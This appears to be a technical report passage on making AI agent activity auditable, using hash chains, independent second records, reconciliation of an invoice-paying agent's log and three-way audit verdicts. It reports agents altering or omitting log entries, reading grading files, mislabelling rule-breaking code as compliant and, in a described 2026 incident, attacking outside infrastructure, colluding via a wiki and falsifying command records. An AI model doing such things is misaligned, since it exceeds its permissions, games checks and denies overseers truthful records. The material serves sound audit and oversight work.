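Recording a checkpoint costs an estimated $6.89 on Ethereum itself and $0.0023 on a second-layer network, which processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum. At one checkpoint a minute, the accounts firm would pay around $9,900 a day on Ethereum or $3.30 on the second-layer network. These estimates are based on measurements from a test network and assumed fees, and actual fees fluctuate.

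The firm still has little reason to choose a ledger. Its auditor visits every year and can receive checkpoints automatically, and a timestamping service can add independent evidence of the date. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves consider a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten sufficient for internal audits, and say that a transparency log or timestamping service may be better when the parties already agree on an auditor. A ledger becomes worthwhile when the parties distrust every available third party or think the one they would use may not last as long as the records.

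### Failures in operation

If the firm loses its private signing key, the public key still verifies old signatures, and the firm can create a new key pair. It should record the change in the log and send the new public key to the auditor, so that nobody can pass off a forged key as the new one. If the firm loses *k*₁ in a forward-secure scheme, nobody can check the keyed hashes. If someone steals a key, the firm can rely only on records that an outside checkpoint covered before the theft.

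A chain preserves the order of records, not their times, so a clock error can lead to a wrong verdict without breaking the chain. If the finance application's clock runs 15 minutes slow, an approval given at 09:17 appears as 09:02, before the payment at 09:14. An anchored checkpoint sets a latest possible time for every record it covers. The runtime can also set an earliest possible time by writing each checkpoint receipt into the log, since the records that follow must be newer than the receipt. To determine whether the approval came before the payment, the auditor should check which record the runtime wrote first.

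Parallel agents can fork a chain by accident. Two processes read 7be0…51 as the latest hash, and each writes a record 41. Both branches are valid, and an auditor can't distinguish the accident from an attempt to keep two histories. Agent Flight Recorder sends all events through a single writer and marks the ones that ran at the same time. A compare-and-set on the latest hash would also work, with the losing process retrying as record 42. A busy firm can instead keep one chain per session and combine the chains' latest hashes in a Merkle tree for each checkpoint.

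The ledger's order can't be relied on to show the order in which agents acted. Brömme notes that transactions from parallel agents may be recorded in an order that reflects fees, batching and network delays.

The most likely failure is that nobody runs the check. A hash chain offers no protection if nobody verifies it until years later, so Crosby and Wallach treat regular auditing as part of the security mechanism. Verification is fast enough to run regularly: *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) measured about 89 microseconds to verify one signature, so a day's 200,000 records would take about 18 seconds and a year's records less than two hours. *Mandato* (2026) describes a plan to time a complete check of a million records against anchored checkpoints, which would be more realistic than this estimate.

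The check should run daily on a machine that the runtime's administrators don't control, using public keys and checkpoints from outside the firm. It should raise an alarm if a checkpoint is missing or a link is broken. Brömme proposes hashing and anchoring the verification reports too, so the firm can later prove when it checked. The firm should also test the alarm from time to time by changing a record in a copy of the log.

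## Checking the log against a second, independent record

Checking hashes and signatures can show that nobody has changed the records in a log, but not that the runtime recorded every action. Suppose the accounts agent marks invoice 4720 as paid without an approval, and the runtime leaves the action out of its log. The log then contains exactly what it would contain if the agent had never touched the invoice, so an auditor who has only the log can't tell that the action happened.

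### Why a verified log can be incomplete

Zhao and colleagues prove this observation. They assume that the audited party never invents an action, that an independent writer, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the audited party can't alter that record. The claim under test could be that every payment had an approval.

Any procedure that reads only the firm's log must give the same result in both histories, because the log is the same in both. A result of "true" for the claim would be wrong in the history where the agent paid invoice 4720, and a result of "false" would be wrong in the other. A procedure that is never wrong can therefore report only that the log is not enough to determine whether the claim is true.

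Signatures and checkpoints don't help, because they cover only the records the runtime has written. The missing payment isn't among them, so both histories have the same signatures, hash chain and auditor-held checkpoint. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorizing and auditing agents on a local machine, describes a similar limit for its signed receipts. Each receipt establishes one entry's place in the chain the host supplies, but gives no evidence about later entries or undisclosed logs.

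A second record solves the problem only if the hidden action would have changed it. The accounting system's history of status changes would expose the payment of invoice 4720. But if the agent could also pay suppliers through a bank portal whose records the auditor never sees, the auditor could still miss those payments. Zhao and colleagues therefore say that independent coverage is necessary, but that a sufficient check needs more, such as a gateway that no action can bypass.

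The proof assumes that an omission leaves no clue in the log. Real omissions may leave clues, such as a message that responds to an error the log doesn't show. In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues tested how often readers notice these clues.

### What readers miss

Dai and colleagues first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, OpenHands and Gemini CLI. They looked for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the runtime, and found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept an append-only log that the runtime itself wrote. One of those logs had a checksum, but the runtime computed that too.

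A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another vendor repeated the work, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts, and also found no framework that met the standard. Human annotators checked other parts of the audit but not this one, and the audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

For the reading test, five of these runtimes worked on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks reproduced failures from production systems, and six came from a public coding benchmark. Dai and colleagues took 115 of the resulting records and made one change to a copy of each. They removed a message or tool result, rewrote one (for example, so that a failing test appeared to pass), or inserted a fabricated one. Three models and a panel of twenty people then judged single copies without seeing the other version.

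| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three per copy | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also rejected two in five clean records, so an auditor who relied on it would spend much of their time on false alarms. Sonnet had a tolerable false-alarm rate but missed half of the alterations. Dai and colleagues kept revising their alteration script until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could not reliably pick out the altered one, so cruder tampering would be easier to spot.

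Omissions were especially hard to detect. The readers also judged records from the test in which aider falsified the record while its hash chain still verified. Sonnet called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones, so it distrusted the honest records more often. When asked whether a record with an invented sentence was faithful, Sonnet flagged all 14 cases, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

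With the record, the same models named the fault in a program in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code. But they overestimated the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. A model's confident and correct diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that the record behind it is complete.

### A ledger outside the runtime

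A runtime has to call the model and act on its environment, so Dai and colleagues then built a second writer to record both. A proxy between the runtime and the model saved every request and reply, and the sandbox recorded every process started and every file changed. These entries went into a ledger, an append-only database outside the runtime's control.

Two programs compare the ledger with the runtime's record. One looks for messages, tool arguments and tool results that are in the ledger but missing from the record, which indicates an omission. The other looks for items in the record with no counterpart in the ledger, which indicates a fabrication or a rewrite. Each record format needs 15 to 26 lines of code to split it into comparable items, and may also need exemptions for text the runtime legitimately writes itself.

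| Test | False or altered records reported | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider writing falsely as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| First set of runs, with rules developed on them | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| Held-out records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exemptions named beforehand |
| A third vendor's model, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

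The last row is the strongest evidence because Dai and colleagues committed every rule and exemption before the first run of that test. For the held-out records, they wrote some exemptions after seeing the data, and without these the false-alarm rate would be 32%. Most of the false alarms had the same harmless cause: the final tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so it never passes through the proxy. To check that the rules were not too lenient, they compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different run, and the program flagged all 199.

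The zero in that row is the number of false alarms. The search for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, all correctly, because of SWE-agent's missing tool calls. These affected 19 runs in this set and 37 of the 412 calls that the model sent. The search missed four of those runs under the thresholds fixed beforehand.

Dai and colleagues later added the two remaining formats under the same rules. The programs reported 52 of 56 alterations and flagged none of 56 clean records. Five of those 52 depend on a correction to the scoring script, which at first misread one runtime's database export.

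An attacker who knows the rules can do better. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to insert 100 false items. All 65 attempts with new text failed. The other 35 repeated a genuine sentence from the same run, and all passed because the program checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence. A stricter version lets each ledger entry match only one item in the record. After a one-line repair, it caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one runtime.

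In the hardest test, the runtime gave false results to the model as well as to the record. On 11 runs, added code changed a failing test result to a pass before either received it. The false result then entered the ledger through the model's traffic, so a ledger of that traffic alone would not have revealed any of the changes. The sandbox had also recorded the test program's failing exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 cases.

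The ledger can't confirm the prompts that a runtime writes, and it records only the exit code of the final tool result, not the text. Whoever operates the sandbox could also rewrite the ledger. To check for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two formats added later, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls. A single operator ran all the runs, and none lasted more than seven minutes, so the results provide little evidence about sessions that last for days. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it was used to check, although Dai and colleagues estimate that 1.08 times would be enough. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call.

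A second record kept in the same program gives weaker protection. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) deleted tool calls from the records of 48 runs by small financial agents. Every shortened record passed a format check. Comparing repeated runs also missed the deletions, because the same calls were missing from each run's record. Comparing the records with a list kept by the code that dispatched the calls exposed the deletion in all 48. But that code ran in the same process as the code that wrote the records, so a fault that affected both would have gone unnoticed.

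### Reconciling the invoice log

Accountants call this kind of comparison reconciliation. For the accounts agent, the second record can be the accounting system's own history of status changes. Entries in the two records match when they share a correlation identifier, which here is the request key (such as S-2291-4711-paid) that the runtime sends with each change. Someone who doesn't run the agent should export the history, and the export should include every change made from the agent's account, even those without a request key.

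Suppose the log and the export for 6 October contain these entries for invoices marked as paid:

| Request key | Runtime log | Accounting system | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-2291-4711-paid | Invoice 4711, 09:14 | Invoice 4711, 09:14, entry 90317 | Match |
| S-2304-4720-paid | Nothing | Invoice 4720, 10:31, entry 90322 | Omission |
| S-2310-4733-paid | Invoice 4733, 11:05, "success" | Nothing | Fabrication |
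| S-2317-4741-paid, in the log only | Invoice 4741, 13:40, "success" | Invoice 4741, 13:52, entry 90340, no key | Ambiguous |

Each record contains three payments, so comparing the counts would not reveal a problem. The auditor has to match individual entries in both directions. To test completeness, the auditor looks for each accounting entry in the log and finds that invoice 4720 is missing. Looking for each log entry in the accounting system tests occurrence, and there the auditor finds no match for invoice 4733.

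The key on entry 90322 suggests that the request came from the runtime, not a colleague, so the log is probably missing a record. The auditor should still look for a saved intent or claim. If one exists, the runtime may have crashed before saving the result, which is a different fault from never recording the action.

For invoice 4733, the runtime may have recorded success without receiving a reply, or someone may have added the entry later. "Fabrication" describes the mismatch and doesn't imply intent. Before calling the entry a fabrication, the auditor should confirm that the export covers the whole day and that the accounting system had no queued changes.

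The record for invoice 4741 has at least two possible explanations. The accounting system may have processed the agent's request late and dropped the key. Or the request may have failed, and a colleague using the same account then marked the invoice as paid by hand. Both records list the invoice as paid, but they don't show who paid it. The accounting system's record of which program or computer sent the change might show which happened. Until then, the auditor should leave the entry open rather than pair the two records just because their invoice numbers match.

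Some differences are normal, and the auditor should list them before looking at the data, as Dai and colleagues did with their exemptions. A retry can appear twice in the log but once in the accounting system, because the key prevents a second change. Proposal P-32 appears only in the log, because the runtime refused it and sent nothing. The auditor therefore can't use the accounting system to check whether the log contains every refusal, and needs a record of what the model proposed instead.

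### Choosing a second writer

| Second writer | What it can record | What it misses | Whom the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts and replies, including proposals the runtime later refused | Whether a tool call ran, and what it changed | The provider, which may also delete its copy early |
| Network or tool gateway | Calls that pass through it, and their results | Local actions and direct connections | Whoever runs the gateway, often the operator |
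| Authorization server | Permissions requested, granted and refused | Whether the agent used a permission, and with what effect | The identity team or an outside provider |
| Operating system | Programs, files and network connections, including those of scripts | What an encrypted request meant | The machine's administrator |
| Receiving service | Requests it accepted, and the resulting changes | Everything the agent did elsewhere | The service |

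A tool gateway is often the easiest source of a second record to add. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) places a separate process between the runtime and an MCP tool server and writes a receipt for each call. The receipt records whether the call completed, returned an error from the tool, was rejected before execution, or was interrupted by a server crash. An interrupted call counts as executed, which is the cautious choice for a payment. The process also removes the signing keys from the tool server's environment, so a compromised server can't forge receipts.

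An authorization component can record more of an agent's activity if the agent needs it for every call. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a separate program holds the agent's credentials and signs each request that uses them. It logs the agent, the action, the target and the decision, including refusals. Each signed request also contains the latest hash of this log, so every service the agent calls receives a checkpoint. For actions that don't use credentials, such as editing a local file, the program still relies on the runtime's report, and the log marks those entries as runtime-reported. An administrator could stop the program, but the gap would be detectable because the program normally sends a signed heartbeat message at regular intervals.

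Operating system records are the best evidence of what scripts do. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) notes that the kernel writes the audit trail on an ordinary computer, whereas an agent's transcript comes from the very process under audit. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) gives the example of a helper script that reads a user's private keys and uploads them. The agent's transcript contains one command, but the system calls show each file and the host that received the data. The paper's tool ran coding agents in an isolated virtual machine and recorded the system calls and network traffic of every process. Its general rules detected four of five categories of attack, with no false alarms in 50 runs and no significant slowdown. The tool also found behaviour that tests of the final result had missed. Among tasks where all three runs passed, 18% included activity unrelated to the task and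 7% included agents reading the grading files.

The accounting system is the best second record for marking invoices as paid because it records the change itself, and the bank's statement can show whether the money moved. A logging proxy or the model provider can keep a record of refused proposals. Zhao and colleagues recommend naming a second writer for each class of consequential action and having it keep only the fields needed for the comparison, since every extra copy creates privacy obligations.

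The choice of second record also depends on the suspected problem. If one administrator can edit both the runtime's log and the accounting database, comparing them can still reveal a software fault like SWE-agent's, but not a payment that the administrator has removed from both.

### Receipts signed by the receiving service

Usually only an accounting system's customer can access its history, and the customer could edit an export before passing it on. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt with its own key. Neither the agent nor its operator has that key, so neither can forge a receipt.

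A payment under Sello would work as follows:

1. The agent presents an authorization token to the accounting service. The token contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner, here the accounts firm, and the token's issuer has signed it.
2. The service verifies the token, then carries out or refuses the action.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, a hash of the input, a hash of the output, the result and the time.
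4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs the encrypted version.
5. It submits the receipt to a public transparency log.

To reconstruct the agent's activity, the owner computes a hash of the token and searches the log for receipts that contain the hash. The owner then checks each receipt's inclusion proof and signature and decrypts the receipt. The encryption key is inside the signed token, so the agent cannot substitute its own key. If someone steals a service's signing key, owners reject receipts that entered the log after the key's revocation date. They use the log's timestamp because a thief could put any time in the receipt.

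Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time needed to send it to a public log. Each receipt is 467 bytes long, whatever the size of the action, because it stores the input and output only as hashes. The firm can hash the arguments in its own log and compare the result with the receipt. If the runtime logged nothing, however, the receipt would show that the agent changed something at 10:31 but not which invoice. The service could add the invoice number in an optional field.

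Sello doesn't guarantee a complete set of receipts either. An inclusion proof shows that a receipt is in the log, but not that the log's operator returned every receipt that matched the search. If 20 match and the operator returns 10, all 10 will pass every check. Figuera suggests three remedies: having the log sign a statement that its results are complete, downloading and searching the whole log, or submitting each receipt to several logs. The current version of Sello includes none of them.

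The larger obstacle is that services have to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and says that services have no reason to issue receipts. Regulation could require receipts, payment networks could make settlement depend on them, or customers could pay more for services that provide them. A regulatory requirement looks distant, since Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention receipts from the services that a system calls. Figuera compares seven other projects and lists none of them as having the receiver sign. Yet he describes one of them, Signet, as including tool servers that sign their responses, so receiver signing may be closer to use than the whole protocol.

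The accounts firm can ask the bank and the accounting software's vendor to send their ordinary transaction records directly to the auditor, without waiting for Sello. These records lack Sello's public log and may be unsigned, but their sources are just as independent.

### What a second record can still miss

An agent can act through a path that no second system records. If the accounts agent emailed a supplier's details from a web mail account, the accounting system would have no record of it. Under Sello, an agent that avoids participating services produces no receipts, so its owner can't distinguish it from an idle agent. The practical remedy is to block the unrecorded paths. Dai and colleagues ran each agent in an isolated network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no connection bypassed it in any of the 84 runs. A firm can do the same with its gateway, although the operating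 system still needs to record actions inside the sandbox.

The comparison fails if the writer of the second record colludes to omit or invent the same events as the runtime. This is less likely if the writer belongs to another organization, or if the log is compared with several independent records. If a payment should appear in the records of the accounting vendor, the bank and the model provider, all three would have to cooperate to conceal it. Figuera describes this as an additional safeguard, not a cryptographic guarantee.

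Shared accounts create doubt even when everyone is honest. In a hypothetical case from Zhao and colleagues, a mail gateway records four emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log passes verification and lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. Giving each agent its own account rules out the last possibility, as long as no person has the password. The accounts firm could have avoided the doubt about invoice 4741 this way.

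Encryption limits what a network gateway can record. The gateway may record that the runtime connected to the accounting system at 10:31, but not which invoice the request concerned. A gateway can instead decrypt each request, record it and encrypt it again, but it then handles every password and document that passes through. *AgentSight* (2025) and *AgentLoupe* (2026) read the text on the agent's machine, just before a software library encrypts it, and link it to the resulting system calls. This works only if the monitor is attached to the right function in the right library. The monitor could miss a program that includes its own encryption code, and *AgentLoupe* captures at most about 128 KiB of each encrypted record. The receiving service can log the decrypted request without such a monitor, because it has to decrypt the request to act on it.

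## Using the records to test a claim or investigate an incident

Reconciling the runtime's log with the accounting system's history showed which entries disagreed on 6 October. It did not show whether the accounts agent had followed the payment rules, because nobody had specified which rule to check, which payments to check, or which records to use. Zhao and colleagues want the auditor and the operator to agree on these points before anyone examines the records. Otherwise, an auditor who had already seen an awkward payment could choose a period that leaves it out.

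### Fixing the claim in advance

A claim is auditable, by their definition, when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of the four, so an auditor cannot test it against any log.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with a firm whose document agent reads one folder, summarizes it and emails documents. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". The researchers constructed the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case contains no measurements. The table compares their version of the claim with one for the accounts agent.

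| Element | Email claim | Invoice claim |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: each external email with an attachment needs a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and that a signed-in person approved before sending | Payment rules, version 12: a manager approves each change to "paid" beforehand |
| Actions and period | Such emails sent by the agent, 1–31 March 2026 | Invoices the agent marked as paid on 6 October 2026 |
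| Records and writers | Agent log (agent); grant log (authorization server); delivery log (mail gateway) | Audit log (runtime); approvals (finance application); status changes (accounting system) |
| Decision rule | The three verdicts below | The same |

The email claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It leaves out emails without attachments and accepts one approval for a batch of documents going to the same recipient. A customer who read only the firm's statement might have expected more.

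### Three verdicts

The decision rule allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met a policy:

- CONTRADICTED: the records establish that an authenticated action in scope broke the policy. If the violation is a missing grant, the log that should contain the grant must be complete for the relevant period.
- SUPPORTED: the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope, and each action met the policy.
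- UNDECIDABLE: the records establish neither, and the auditor names the missing record.

A single exception disproves a claim about every action, such as that every email the agent sent was approved. If the gateway recorded an email from the agent and a complete grant log contains no grant for it, the claim is false. Supporting the claim is harder because an unseen violation would also make it false. A thousand approved emails do not support it if the agent could have sent another without leaving a trace in any independent record.

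On 6 October, the accounting system recorded a payment of invoice 4720 that carried the runtime's request key. If the finance application's list of approvals is complete and contains none for that payment, the invoice claim is CONTRADICTED, regardless of who marked invoice 4741 as paid. If the list contains a timely approval, the missing log record for invoice 4720 is a logging fault, and the claim remains UNDECIDABLE because of invoice 4741.

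### The email case in five states of evidence

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain, although the task involves only one outside lawyer. The configuration shows what the agent could have done in March, but not what it did, so the claim is UNDECIDABLE.

State B adds the three logs, which agree about email tx-19. The authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 on 4 March that the user Alvarez approved grant g-5531. The gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and attachment hash. This email met P-7, but confirming the claim about March still requires a matching grant for every other delivery that month.

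The violation in state C is email tx-23, in which the agent sent an attachment to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation that Alvarez gave in the agent's chat window, but no reference to a grant. The gateway confirms the delivery, and the authorization server's log has no grant that covers the email. If that log is complete, the claim is CONTRADICTED.

In state D, the agent's record of email tx-31 lists no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The authorization server's log for that hour was lost during a storage migration. Alvarez may have approved the email, and the only evidence of it may have been in that log, so the verdict is UNDECIDABLE rather than a violation. Zhao and colleagues report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. Otherwise, an operator could benefit from losing logs, since missing evidence would only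 turn a violation into an open question.

The fourth email is a case of State E. The gateway recorded it, but the agent's signed and verified log omits it, and the authorization server has no grant for it. The verdict is UNDECIDABLE because people may also use the account. The gateway could settle whether the agent sent the email by recording which program submitted each message.

The fourth email and tx-23 look the same at the gateway because both are deliveries from the same account without a grant. Only the agent's own record of tx-23 shows that the agent sent it. The contradiction in state C therefore depends on the assumption that the audited party never records an action it did not take. An auditor could avoid this assumption by having the gateway identify the program that sent each email.

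### Why a chat confirmation is not a grant

The verdict on tx-23 is a violation even though Alvarez apparently clicked "yes", and it does not establish what Alvarez wanted. It rests on P-7, which requires a grant, and the agent's interface recorded only that somebody using the account had confirmed something. AIMS, the IETF draft on agent authorization, likewise states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

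Changing the policy to accept chat confirmations would not make the claim easier to support. If only the agent's interface writes the confirmation, the same entry could appear whether or not a person approved the email. Zhao and colleagues prove that no reliable decision rule can return SUPPORTED in that case. An independent record has to show both the approval and the arguments it covered, here the recipient and the attachment.

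A firm might respond by having someone approve each email separately through the authorization server. Zhao and colleagues warn that this may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine suggests. They prefer one approval for a clearly limited batch, which an auditor can still check. Neither kind of approval shows that the person understood what they were approving.

### Claims about versions and test scores

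Other claims need different decision rules. To test the claim that the deployed agent is the documented one, an auditor compares the versions of the model, tools and approval controls in the run records with those in the documentation.

A claim such as "our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions" needs a comparison with a trivial method. Zhao and colleagues reran their own benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. A set of security rules scored 0.654 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms, while flagging every configuration scored 0.601. The rules' score ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 across the sources, and on two of the six they did slightly worse than flagging everything. The pooled score is therefore weak evidence of how the rules would perform on a new firm's agents.

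### Tracing a failure backwards

An investigator often starts with a bad outcome instead of a claim. Shah and Kathrotia describe a five-step failure that spans two sessions, which the following constructed example adapts to the accounts firm. The manager has told the agent, "Save no bank details that finance hasn't confirmed." In a later session, the agent sends money to account X, which belongs to a fraudster. The investigator follows the input identifiers back from the payment:

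| Record | Session | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Later | The payment went to account X, under an approval that named the invoice but no account |
| Context assembly | Later | The account number came from a note in memory |
| Memory write | Earlier | The agent took the note from a supplier's PDF, and nothing verified it |
| Compaction | Earlier | The summary had already dropped the manager's instruction |
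| Observation | Earlier | The PDF entered the prompt as untrusted supplier text |

The fifth step in Shah and Kathrotia's example is an incomplete rollback. After the payment, the runtime restored its files but kept the old cache on the model server. The rollback record would show this, because no fresh cache identifier accompanies the snapshot. The incomplete rollback did not cause the payment, but it could affect what the agent does next.

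The investigator can use the state versions to decide what to repair. Replaying the authoritative state to the version in force just before the payment lets the investigator run the same checks again. If a check now fails, the runtime skipped it or ran it incorrectly. If every check passes, the runtime followed its rules, but the rules were inadequate. That is the case here, because no rule compares the account with a confirmed one.

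Intermediate records matter because the cause is often far from the visible damage. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of code patches that passed their functional tests but contained vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities rarely originated in the edit that added them to the code. Judges agreed more often on the type of origin than on the exact step, and they agreed least when they had only the final file.

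Finding the technical cause does not determine who is responsible. The compaction software dropped the instruction, but somebody also decided to let the agent pay accounts based on its own notes. Shah and Kathrotia cite a theoretical analysis of teams of people and agents, which finds that once the team's combined autonomy passes a threshold and its members' actions form a feedback loop, no rule for assigning responsibility can satisfy four basic requirements of accountability at once.

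### Automated failure attribution

Reading long traces takes time, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the step that caused a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines this step as the earliest step *e* whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is the probability that the predicted step *ê* is correct, *P*(*ê* = *e*). Agent accuracy only requires the prediction to name the right agent, which may have acted many times.

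The best-known benchmark is Who&When, a collection of failure logs from multi-agent systems. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes how the benchmark's creators gave a model the whole log at once, one step at a time, or in halves, as in a binary search. Shah and Kathrotia report that the best of these methods found the step responsible for the failure in only 14.2% of cases, a figure that is now mainly of historical interest.

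Several methods from 2026 reportedly improve failure attribution. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to encode the text and a smaller model to score each step. It reports higher accuracy than LLM-based methods with much less computation. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) models how an error spreads from one step to the next. It reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compared on both parts of Who&When, but every method was still markedly less accurate at identifying the step than the agent.

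A wrong prediction can also be far from the right step. In tests with a small model, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that most predictions were within five steps of the right one for logs from agent systems built by an algorithm. For logs from systems designed by hand, many predictions missed by more than 30 steps. An investigator can use such a prediction as a starting point but should not base a verdict on it.

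Better records may help more than a better model. DeFA, a method Shah and Kathrotia cite, infers which events depended on which others and traces the failure back through those links. A runtime that stores input and output identifiers already has the links. Shah and Kathrotia achieved 98.3% accuracy with such records, but they planted the faults themselves and designed the records to expose them, so the figure is not comparable with the Who&When results.

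### What the records showed in two 2026 incidents

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations compromised parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Their task was to exploit designated weaknesses and submit answer strings as proof. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) reports that many agents had already obtained the strings by unauthorized means but kept attacking because they expected a check on how they had obtained them. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so a correct answer alone could not show whether an agent had followed the rules.

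Besides the scores, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). They also had about 1.2 million file fragments from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. From such evidence, the research organization METR established in its August 2026 report that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that these agents seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked.

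The independent investigation by METR and Redwood, another AI safety organization, reports that some agents developed ways to make command records misrepresent their actions. To correct such entries, an investigator would need a record the agents could not alter. The agents' reasoning text is useful evidence of what they were trying to do, but it may be inaccurate, like any explanation a model gives of itself.

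There was so much material that METR used AI models to read most of it. METR spent roughly $400,000 on the models and had to ask OpenAI to raise its processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Hall and Thompson question how the investigators could know that these models described the evidence correctly. A log with one structured record per action would have left less text to read, but the investigators would still have needed the transcripts to study motives.

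The dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and from Fortune's coverage that month and in September.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 9 |
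| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their reports | 46 |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. The transcripts were detailed enough to reconstruct the events afterwards, but records can help limit the damage only if someone sees them in time and acts on them.

In another incident, outside researchers traced agent activity through posts on a little-known German wiki. They are quoted in Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The agents were supposed to read the internet without writing to it, but they used the wiki to exchange answers and techniques. Its public pages served as an unplanned second record. The researchers say that agent activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, and they think OpenAI probably intervened.

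OpenAI later acknowledged the "wiki incident" and said it was working on a framework for when and how to share such incidents. A firm that runs agents should settle this before an incident occurs. Its plan can name the person who decides whether to notify an affected supplier, set a deadline that runs from discovery, and require the log to record when each person learned of the problem. Without those times, an auditor who can reconstruct what the agent did may still be unable to determine how long the firm waited to tell anyone.

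### How often to review

Reviews can find past violations, and they may also discourage future ones. In the standard economic account, which Gans and Holden take from Gary Becker's work on crime, an offender is deterred when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. With *p* as the chance of an audit, *s* as the penalty and *g* as the gain, the condition is

*p* × *s* > *g*

If the penalty is 20 times the gain, auditing slightly more than one action in 20 is enough to make the expected penalty exceed the gain, and at 1,000 times the gain, slightly more than one in 1,000 is enough. The penalty can be larger than any fine a person could pay, because whoever trains an AI agent sets it in the training objective.

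In Gans and Holden's model, where agents can hide their misconduct, more auditing deters some violations, but the agents that still break the rules hide their actions better. A fall in detected violations could therefore mean better behaviour, better concealment or both.

Rare audits can still deter every type of agent in the model if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance which actions the auditor will check. A simplified version of the formula, which is not the model itself, shows why the first condition matters. If evidence survives in only a fraction *q* of cases, deterrence requires *p* × *q* × *s* > *g*. When *q* is zero, no audit rate or penalty is enough, so deterrence has to come from making the violation less rewarding, for example by giving an agent credit for stopping, or from making concealment harder or less worthwhile.

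This is a theoretical argument from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and it does not measure any agent's behaviour. But in an experiment described in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), the threat of a review deterred only one of the models in the main, registered comparison, whereas a one-sentence rule stopped the cheating in all of them. In the same experiment, 22% of the agents' reports described rule-breaking code as compliant, so a review that relied on those reports would have missed much of the cheating. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), another theoretical analysis, adds that a threat loses its deterrent effect when agents watch others break the rules for days without consequence.

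The accounts firm did not train its model and can't attach penalties to the model's objective. Its reviews serve mainly to find faults, so their frequency should depend on how quickly a fault could cause harm and how much the reviewers can read. A program can check every payment daily against structural rules, such as the requirement for an earlier approval. People can then read a random sample of sessions for problems that no rule covers.

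If one session in 100 contains a problem, a random sample of 50 sessions will include no problem sessions about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). A sample of 300 will include none about 5% of the time. Someone outside the runtime should draw the sample after the sessions end, so that nothing the agent reads could reveal which sessions are in it.

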